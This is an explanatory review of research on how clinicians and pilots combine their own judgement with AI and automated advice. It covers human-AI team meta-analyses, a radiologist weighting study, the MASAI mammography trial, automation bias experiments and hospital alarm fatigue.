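The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in *Nature Human Behaviour* is a broad test of how well people and AI perform together. According to MIT Sloan's announcement, *Humans and AI* (2024), it pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The same researchers' 2026 update pooled 1,955 results from almost entirely different studies. In both analyses, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations in 2024 and 0.35 in 2026. These are standard deviations of task performance, which are not the same units as d′.

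The 2026 shortfall comes from only 54 experiments, because most of the others never tested the AI by itself. Removing eight outliers reduced the shortfall to −0.20. The comparison is also harsh, because it uses whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Researchers learn which one that was only after the experiment, and a hospital choosing between its nurses and its software may not know in advance.

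The 2024 results differed by task. When people had to make a decision, such as spotting deepfakes, forecasting demand or diagnosing a patient, the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, it often did better. Judging an alert is a decision, so the first result applies here. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

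The result also depended on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can oversee AI, summarises the 2024 finding: the combination beat both when people outperformed the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI outperformed people. The paper also notes that the overall shortfall disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. This might have meant that people were learning to work with AI, but the 2026 update found a shortfall again with newer systems.

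In the update, Vaccaro and colleagues again found that AI helped people most when it was better at the task than they were. People also gained more when the AI explained its answer, and crowdworkers gained less than other participants. The researchers treat these patterns as descriptive because experiments that differ in one respect usually differ in others.

### How radiologists weigh software's advice

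The pooled figures show that combinations fall short, but not why. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) investigated the reason by measuring how 227 professional radiologists changed their minds. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. They saw each X-ray either alone or with the AI's estimated probabilities of various problems, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some radiologists read the same patient under every condition, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier reading. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference diagnosis, so "accuracy" here means agreement with experts.

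The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's estimate with the AI's reached 0.88. In terms of d′, that is a rise from about 1.5 to about 1.7, well below the 2.1 that two independent judges, each at 1.5, could reach.

Radiologists who saw the AI's estimates moved their own about 18% closer to them and took 4% longer. Their accuracy did not improve on average, because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The AI's estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a problem was absent and when the radiologist was unsure. They reduced accuracy when the AI was unsure and when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, made radiologists slightly more accurate.

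Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model in which an ideal judge adds the full weight of independent new evidence to their existing belief, measured in log odds. The researchers estimated that the radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26, where 1 is ideal.

For example, suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a problem, and the AI's independent evidence multiplies the odds of a problem by eight. The estimate should rise to 67%, but with the radiologists' weights it rises to about 34%.

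The same weights would also produce the pattern in the pooled experiments. Suppose again that two independent judges have d′ values of 1.0 and 2.5. If the person is the weaker judge and gives the AI a weight of 0.26 and themselves 0.88, the pair reaches about 2.3, which is far better than the person alone but worse than the AI. If the person is the stronger judge, the same weights give 2.6, which is better than either alone, because trusting your own opinion too much does little harm when it is the better one.

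Too little trust in the AI can't explain why its advice sometimes made radiologists' judgements worse, though, because a move in the right direction helps even if it is too small. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a problem affects 15% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 50% chance of the problem, and the AI estimates 30%. The radiologist should lower the estimate even though 30% is above the usual rate, because the AI examined the same shadow and gave a lower probability than one would expect if the radiologist were right. In the experiment, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, whereas an ideal judge would have lowered them.

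The researchers then sorted the readings by how ignoring this overlap would affect the radiologist's judgement. In 22.5% of readings, it would push the radiologist in the wrong direction, and the radiologists did worse with the AI's estimate. In 52%, it would push them the right way but possibly too far, and they did somewhat worse. They did much better in the remaining 25%, and the gains and losses almost exactly cancelled out.

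The AI was an image classifier from 2019, and the radiologists knew they were reading old cases with no patient waiting. They had seen its output on 50 example cases and only 16% thought it inaccurate, so they weren't simply hostile to it. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice often find the opposite problem, that people give software too much weight. Both findings can hold because the same person can trust software too little on one case and too much on another.

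### Randomised trials of diagnostic advice

The evidence from randomised trials is thinner. *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) pooled five trials with 12,657 participants and found that clinicians with AI support were 0.18 standard deviations more accurate (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.36). When the researchers left out the trial with the largest effect, the estimate fell to 0.14 and its interval included zero. They calculated that the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from −0.24 to 0.60.

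Even this modest estimate deserves little weight. The four imaging trials have a combined effect of 0.38, and the fifth trial, with 58 doctors, has an effect of 0.02. One trial that small can't pull the average down to 0.18, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The largest trial also appears in the text as a test of chest X-ray software, but its title in the reference list is for a study of bleeding in the brain.

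*Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review from October 2026, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software marks findings in images or during a procedure. Randomised trials support both uses, although in the largest breast screening trial the software did more than advise.

### Dividing the cases

If people are bad at combining their own opinion with the software's, a hospital can let the software decide some cases alone and give the others to people.

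Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI for one common finding, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If missing a problem costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As misses become more expensive, radiologists should handle more cases, up to 51%, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate. The most accurate division saved about $4.90 per patient compared with having a radiologist read everything. An ideal judge would use the AI's estimate far more often, so this advice depends on radiologists still making the same mistakes. The researchers did not test the division on working radiologists, who might behave differently if they knew that the AI had already removed the easy cases.

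The 2026 meta-analysis also gives some support for dividing the work. Experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task showed larger gains over people alone, and their results also compared better with those of the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger.

The Swedish MASAI trial is the best-known test of dividing the work in practice. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two breast screening groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read those with a low or intermediate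 score, and two read those with a high score. The software also showed the radiologists what it had found.

About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single radiologist, and the reading workload fell by 44%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Screening with AI met the researchers' criterion of being at most 20% worse, but the trial can't establish that it prevents interval cancers.

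Sensitivity rose from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the rise comes from extra cancers found at screening. Based on the published rates, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that would not have caused trouble for many years, if ever. However, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which are more likely to be harmless.

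MASAI mostly compared one radiologist using software with two radiologists, because its control group had two radiologists per mammogram. Unlike a trial of advice on each case, it can't show whether a radiologist reads a given mammogram better with the software's marks than without them. The trial sorted mammograms by risk, showed marks and removed the second reader all together, so nobody can separate the effects of these changes using its results. A hospital that adds alerts to a ward without changing who checks which patient therefore shouldn't expect MASAI's benefits. MASAI also never left a mammogram entirely to the software, so it did not test the fuller division of work between radiologists and software that Agarwal and colleagues propose.

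In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a meeting of radiologists, even if neither reader had picked it out. Adding this third opinion improved on conventional reading. The radiologists couldn't give the score too much or too little weight until the meeting, but the method saves no reading time because two people still look at every image.

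## Automation bias: accepting wrong advice and missing what was not flagged

Radiologists who saw an AI's estimates for chest X-rays gave them too little weight on average. Automation bias is the opposite mistake of giving automated advice too much weight, and it can cause two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as treating a healthy patient because an alert went off. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the software didn't flag it. Experiments have found high rates of both, but in many of them people still made better decisions with the software than without it, because its advice was usually right.

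### The flight simulator experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flying task with a computer aid and people who did it without one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

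The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It failed to announce six events, and students using the aid missed 41% of these, while students without it missed 3%. It gave wrong instructions for another six, and students followed 65% of those. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, although students could check them by looking at another part of the same screen.

In the study by Skitka and colleagues, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, and students without it to 83.7. The abstract says that participants without the aid did better, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

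Professional pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The pilots knew of five other indicators that could confirm a fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine, yet they later answered on a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. *Automation bias*, a study of pilots in simulated flights by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that the pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Asking people how they reached a decision is therefore a poor way to find out whether they checked.

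### How often wrong advice changes a decision

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviews the evidence with a focus on healthcare. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), gives the review in full. Of the 13,821 papers the search found, 74 met the criteria. Most of these found that people performed better overall with decision support. Wrong advice, however, raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (risk ratio 1.26, confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

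The 26% comes from only four of the 74 studies. In three of them doctors read electrocardiograms (ECGs), and in the fourth nurses checked medication orders. Clinicians who saw wrong advice made the matching error in 231 of 427 cases (54%), and those without advice made it in 172 of 407 (42%). So more than three quarters of the errors made after wrong advice would probably have happened without it. Counting all of them as automation bias will greatly overstate the effect.

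A more informative measure is how often people abandoned a correct answer after seeing the advice. This happened in 6% to 11% of cases in four studies that Goddard reviewed. In the study with the 6% figure, though, the software helped doctors reach the correct diagnosis in another 12% of cases.

Goddard then ran an experiment in which 26 British general practitioners (GPs) each chose a prescription for 20 written cases. After each choice, they saw advice from software, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, with 68 answers changed for the better and 27 for the worse. The GPs moved to the right answer after 19% of the correct advice and away from it after 17% of the wrong advice, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad and benefited mainly because most of it was good.

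### How accurate advice has to be

Whether decision support helps on balance depends on how often it is right and how strongly people respond. Let *a* be the share of advice that is correct. *G* is the gain in accuracy when the advice is correct, and *L* is the loss when it is wrong, both compared with people working alone. Then

net gain = *a* × *G* − (1 − *a*) × *L*

which is zero when

*a* = *L* / (*G* + *L*)

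The break-even accuracy is how often an aid must be right for its benefits to equal its harms. In the flying task, when the aid was right, students who had it got 94% of the events right, compared with 82% for students without it, a gain of about 13 points. When the aid was wrong or silent, they got 47% right, compared with 99%, a loss of about 52 points. The break-even accuracy was therefore 52/65, or 80%. The aid was right 88% of the time, so it improved overall performance by about five points. This estimate is rough, partly because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as correct, even if the student pressed the wrong button.

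The same calculation for Goddard's GPs gives a gain of 18.7 points and a loss of 17.3, so the break-even accuracy was only about 48%. One reason for the difference is that the students could get nearly everything right by reading the gauges, while the GPs were wrong half the time on their own, so wrong advice could reduce the students' accuracy more.

*G* and *L* can also change as software improves, because people check a reliable system less often. If the aid had been right 95% of the time and the students had repeated every one of its errors, they would still have beaten the students without an aid by about seven points, which is more than they gained from the real aid. But the formula counts all errors as equally bad. If one of the aid's few errors were to miss the only real engine fire, higher average accuracy would not make up for it.

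Omission errors need a different calculation on a hospital ward, where events are rare and most patients never get an alert. Suppose that nurses without software notice 50 of every 100 patients who develop sepsis, and that with software they respond to 90% of the correct alerts (the numbers are invented). If the software flags 60 of the 100, the nurses respond to 54, which is better than before even if they notice none of the others. If it flags only 33, as the first version of Epic's model did at Michigan, they respond to about 30, and must notice 20 of the 67 unflagged patients to do as well as before. If the alerts make them less watchful and they notice fewer than 20, they would miss more patients with the software than without it.

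### Experiments with misleading AI

In a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians could recognise bad AI advice. They showed hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports 457 participants. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports 572, but the two groups the researchers compared add up to 457.

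For each patient, the clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed the first two cases without AI, then saw an AI's predictions for six more. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that the clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3, mainly because they diagnosed diseases that the patients didn't have.

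About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation in the form of an image showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The biased model relied on areas unrelated to the disease, and the researchers expected clinicians to notice this and ignore its predictions, but most apparently didn't. According to Healthcare Dive, the explanations recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, which could be due to chance.

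By the break-even formula, AI without explanations would have helped these clinicians only if at least 80% of the predictions came from the standard model. With explanations, the threshold is 67%, because the gain from the standard model was larger (4.4 points) and the loss from the biased one smaller (9.1). But these thresholds are averages across patients and can mislead, because a model may be reliable for some kinds of patients and biased for others. According to an editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, clinicians who defer to the AI will help the patients for whom it works well and harm the others.

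Jabbour's team used image-based explanations, but later models can write fluent arguments for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

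About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not affect scores on the three cases without them, they lowered scores on the three cases that contained them by about 28 points.

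No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether these physicians would have done better without it. The 14-point difference also includes cases that physicians would have got wrong alone but right with correct advice, so it overstates how much the errors misled them.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Goddard concluded from the review that trust is possibly the strongest cause of over-reliance. In the prescribing experiment, GPs who said they trusted the software changed their answers more often. They also made more changes from right to wrong, but that difference could be due to chance.

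However, people can follow advice they don't trust. Four of the GPs called the advice unreliable, yet all four changed some answers after seeing it, and two changed a right answer to a wrong one. Skitka's students thought their aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Students who followed more of its wrong instructions tended to agree more that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the task (a correlation of 0.66). This is only a correlation, and students may have described the aid this way because they had noticed how much they relied on it.

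Workload is another common explanation for automation bias, and the evidence is mixed. Several studies in Goddard's review found more over-reliance in complex tasks or under a heavy workload, but in one, harder trials made people inspect the data more closely. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, reports that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, and that it gets worse as the software becomes harder to check. This is worrying for ambiguous signals. A student can check a gauge at a glance, but a midwife checking software's reading of a fetal heart trace has to interpret the whole trace herself.

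There is less direct evidence on time pressure, which Goddard planned to test but recruited too few GPs to study. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch errors when the software is usually right, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, which would make omission errors the harder kind to prevent.

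Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

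Experienced people may also ignore good advice more often. In Goddard's experiment, GPs with more years of practice changed their answers less often, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and their final answers were no more accurate. Some studies in the review found that inexperienced users made the most errors by over-relying on the software but also gained the most from it.

### What reduces over-reliance

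A common suggestion is to have people record their own judgement before they see the software's. Goddard's GPs did this and still gave up a correct prescription 17% of the time when the advice was wrong. That is much less than the losses in the mammogram experiment, though the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. The drawback is that people may then ignore good advice too. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, point out that doctors tend not to follow advice once they have a leading diagnosis. Their randomised trial with computer-simulated patients found that early suggestions improved accuracy. Asking for people's own judgement first is therefore more attractive when the software is often wrong.

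Software can also show a confidence level with its advice. One study in Goddard's review found that people relied on advice more appropriately when each piece came with its own up-to-date confidence level than when they saw one overall figure for the system. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on 72 AI-trained physicians. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and a rating averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

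This is promising, but the physicians may not have become any less biased. The traffic light gave them information about which recommendations were wrong, so they could have done better by trusting the light as uncritically as others trusted ChatGPT. The benefit would shrink wherever the three rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, which seems more likely with a language model's own errors than with errors researchers planted. The trial's results also don't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the ratings.

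Explanations have done worse than these confidence ratings. In a study that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates as one of the most reliable, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the predictions. The last gain could be due to chance. Romeo and Conti found that explanations may make people more willing to accept software but not improve their decisions, and that simplistic explanations can reinforce misplaced trust.

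Training people about automation bias helps somewhat. Skitka compared 48 students who flew alone with 48 pairs, and told some of them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. *Check the box!*, a study of automated recruitment that summarises the flight research, reports that students with this training did better than those without it. It also reports that pairs were as prone to automation bias as individuals. Goddard's review suggests that training mostly reduces commission errors. The Pakistani physicians did much worse with flawed advice despite 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without it.

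Holding people accountable for their decisions has had inconsistent results. Two of the studies in Goddard's review found that it made people more vigilant, but when Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would be accountable, the instruction made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, which could mean that careful pilots feel accountable, and that telling careless pilots they are accountable doesn't make them careful. Romeo and Conti recommend software that requires users to check its output actively, because extra effort spent on checking has reduced complacency in experiments.

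Goddard reports a study in which displays of a system's status misled people less than displays that told them what to do, and another in which people were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was prominent on the screen. A hospital could apply the first finding by having an alert state that a patient's blood pressure has fallen for three hours, rather than telling the nurse to start treatment for sepsis. The nurse would have to think about the cause, which takes longer and would be a disadvantage if the software were usually right about it.

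### What written cases can't show

Nobody's health depended on the answers in these clinical experiments, and participants couldn't do most of what clinicians do when they are unsure, such as examining the patient again, ordering another test, asking a colleague or waiting an hour. On a ward, those steps would catch some of the wrong advice that changes an answer on a screen before it reached a patient. But participants also had no other patients to look after, and the JAMA editorial argues that time pressure in real work is likely to make errors from automation bias worse.

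The experiments also used unusual error rates. In both language model trials, half of the ChatGPT recommendations shown to some physicians were wrong, and 30% of the suggestions for the later mammograms were wrong. People may respond differently to software that makes one mistake a month. At the other extreme, most sepsis alerts are false, which can lead to alarm fatigue instead. A hospital therefore can't use the rates of automation bias in these trials to predict how often its own staff will follow wrong advice.

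Volunteers may not be typical either. Goddard's main invitation went to 3,005 people, and only 26 GPs finished the experiment.

Evidence from real care is scarcer, but it confirms that clinicians follow wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models for treating infectious diseases, cites a study of computer-read ECGs that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a mix-up between Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, and diltiazem, a heart drug. A pharmacy worker accepted the wrong drug in the ordering system. A nurse then noticed that the drug cabinet's screen did not match a handwritten entry in the patient's record, but trusted the screen.

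### Loss of skill

People who use decision support for a long time may also get worse at the task itself. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* notes that people who rely on automation can find their skills weakened when they have to take over. Aviation Today raises the same concern about pilots and suggests, without giving data, that those who regularly switch off the computer to practise are probably better at monitoring it too.

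The flight experiments and the language model trials can't detect a loss of skill, because they lasted a few hours at most. Researchers would have to test the same people without the software before and after months of using it. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* discusses a study that followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of hospital training with AI diagnostic tools. That was long enough, but the study measured critical thinking by self-report. A student who relied on good software could feel more capable while getting worse at diagnosing patients without it.

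Loss of skill would also distort later trials of the software. If staff have become worse at working alone, the group without decision support will do badly, and the software will appear more useful than it was when the hospital bought it.

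## Alarm fatigue: what many false alerts do to the response

People are prone to automation bias when they trust software that is usually right, but frequent false alarms can cause alarm fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly or less often. Most alarms from bedside hospital monitors are false. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a patient who died at a prestigious American hospital in 2010. Several low heart rate alarms went off before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

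In laboratory experiments, people respond less to alerts that are often wrong. The evidence from real wards and air traffic control is more mixed, partly because nurses and controllers seem good at telling which alerts matter. Hospitals could greatly reduce alarms, but few studies have included enough serious events to show whether patients would stay as safe.

### False alarms and alarms that need no action

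An alarm is false if the monitor misread the signal. For example, electrical noise from a patient brushing their teeth can look like a deadly heart rhythm. Other alarms are correct but need no action, such as when the patient's heart races for a few seconds and then recovers.

Drew's team measured how often each happened with ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers and can kill. Four nurse scientists checked alarms from five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, against each patient's other recorded signals, such as blood pressure. One patient had 334 real episodes, each of which an implanted device quickly stopped. Apart from these, the monitors gave 3,527 alarms for this rhythm:

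- 3,352 were false.
- 156 were correct, but the rhythm lasted less than 30 seconds, too short for guidelines to recommend drug treatment.
- 12 were correct and lasted longer. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients involved died.
- The nurses couldn't classify the other seven.

Better signal processing can remove false alarms, but a monitor that never misread a signal would still go off for every harmless burst of fast beats. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) reports that in intensive care at a children's hospital, 76% of the alarms about patients' condition were correct, but only 13% were actionable, meaning that they led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. On an ordinary ward there, 39% were correct and 1% were actionable. Of the heart rate alarms in intensive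 care, 95% were correct but only 1% were actionable.

### How many alarms staff get

In March 2013, monitors for the 461 patients in the San Francisco units produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. The nurse scientists checked all 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythms, including ventricular tachycardia, and found that 88.8% were false.

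A few patients produced a large share of the alarms. One patient, whose heart gave a weak electrical signal in most of the leads, produced 45% of the alarms the nurses checked. Even if all of these were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. Another patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit or silenced the alarm for the irregular rhythm, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

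Newer counts are also high. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* reports 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments in October and November 2023. About 85% were technical alarms, which cover problems such as a loose sensor. At the two busier hospitals, an alarm went off about every 30 seconds. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue* reports 565,413 alarms from blood-oxygen sensors in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less.

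### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* names two ways people can trust an alert system. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance is staying relaxed when there is no alert.

In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, which is how readily people respond to alerts. Suppose that 1% of patients on a ward have a real event, the software catches 80% of these events, and an improvement cuts its false alarm rate from 10% to 1%. The share of alerts that are real rises from 7.5% to about 45%, but the risk for a patient with no alert stays at about 0.2%. The nurse should answer alerts more readily but has no reason to watch the other patients differently. If the software starts to miss more events, however, patients with no alert are at higher risk, and the nurse should check them more often.

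In experiments, false alarms also reduce reliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was hard to read. Some had an aid that announced when the gauge went out of range. One version caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and another gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The version with false alarms was silent only when nothing was wrong, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. They kept checking anyway, and controlled the joystick worse than students with a perfect aid. They also detected failures less well than students with no aid (a d′ of 2.04 against 3.03). Students whose aid missed failures fell in between, with a d′ of 2.61.

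Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found the same asymmetry when 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. A red light meant the digit was probably there, and a green light meant it probably wasn't. For two groups, the green light was right 90% of the time, but the red light was right 95% of the time for one and 75% for the other. The students with the less accurate red light ignored the green one altogether. In the other pair of groups, the green light's accuracy made no difference to how much students trusted the red one. The researchers suggest that people may notice an alert system's false alarms more than its misses, or may be so afraid of missing something that any error makes them less willing to relax.

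People can perform better with an alerting system that gives more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a traffic display that warned of approaching aircraft. In one experiment the display produced as many false alarms as misses, and in another it produced four times as many false alarms as misses. Pilots complied less with the second display, but they judged conflicts more accurately and flew better. Even in that experiment, only 28% of the alerts were false, a much smaller share than on a hospital ward.

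### Probability matching

When people can't tell which alerts are real, many respond to roughly the share they expect to be real, which psychologists call probability matching. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about nine in ten participants did this. If a quarter of the alarms were real, they answered about a quarter of them. The others mostly answered all of the alarms or none.

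Probability matching, which means answering alerts at the rate at which they turn out to be real, is a poor strategy. Suppose that 10 of every 100 alerts are real, and that checking a false alarm does one unit of harm and missing a real event does 19. Answering all 100 alerts then does 90 units of harm, and answering none does 190. Someone who answers ten at random will on average catch one real event, miss nine and waste nine checks, which does 180 units of harm. If the alerts all look alike, it is always best to answer all of them or none, depending on whether the chance that an alert is real is above the threshold at which acting becomes worthwhile.

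Some people respond to warnings too much rather than too little. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students partly adjusted to a warning's accuracy but kept responding to warnings that carried no useful information.

Nurses can usually tell alerts apart by what they know about the patients, such as who has a loose sensor and who had surgery that morning. If they can use this knowledge to choose which alarms to answer, they may catch most of the real events by responding to only one in ten.

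### How nurses respond on the ward

In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide, a paediatrician at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and his colleagues used video cameras in patients' rooms to film 36 nurses for 210 hours. They timed how long a nurse who was out of the room took to come in or look through a window after a potentially serious alarm. They then grouped the alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

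| Unit | Earlier non-actionable alarms | Half answered within | Three quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes |
| Ward | 0–29 | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| Ward | 30–79 | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| Ward | 80 or more | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

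Responses in intensive care became much slower as the number of earlier alarms increased. On the ward, the typical response time barely changed, but the slowest responses became much slower.

Slower responses after many alarms are what alarm fatigue would look like, but there are other possible explanations. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours may be busier in general. The nurse may also have checked the patient several times already and found that a sensor keeps slipping, in which case a slow response to the next alarm is reasonable. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were.

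The team then ran a larger study on one medical unit, with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. After adjustment for other factors, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer made a difference to response time. Nurses with a single patient responded in a median of 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 for nurses with more than two. Nurses with less than a year of experience took 4.4 minutes, compared with 8.8 for more experienced nurses. Nurses also responded about twice as fast to patients who had already had an actionable alarm.

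The overall median response time was 10.4 minutes, but nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in a median of 1.2 minutes. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports an average of less than a minute for actionable alarms, which suggests that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms were important. However, that average comes from at most 50 alarms, and a fast average would not make up for one missed cardiac arrest.

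Nurses decide not to respond to many alarms. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) describes how researchers followed nine nurses for 61 hours at another large children's hospital. When an alarm went off while the nurse was outside the room, the nurse went in to check only a third of the time, and otherwise judged that the alarm didn't warrant it.

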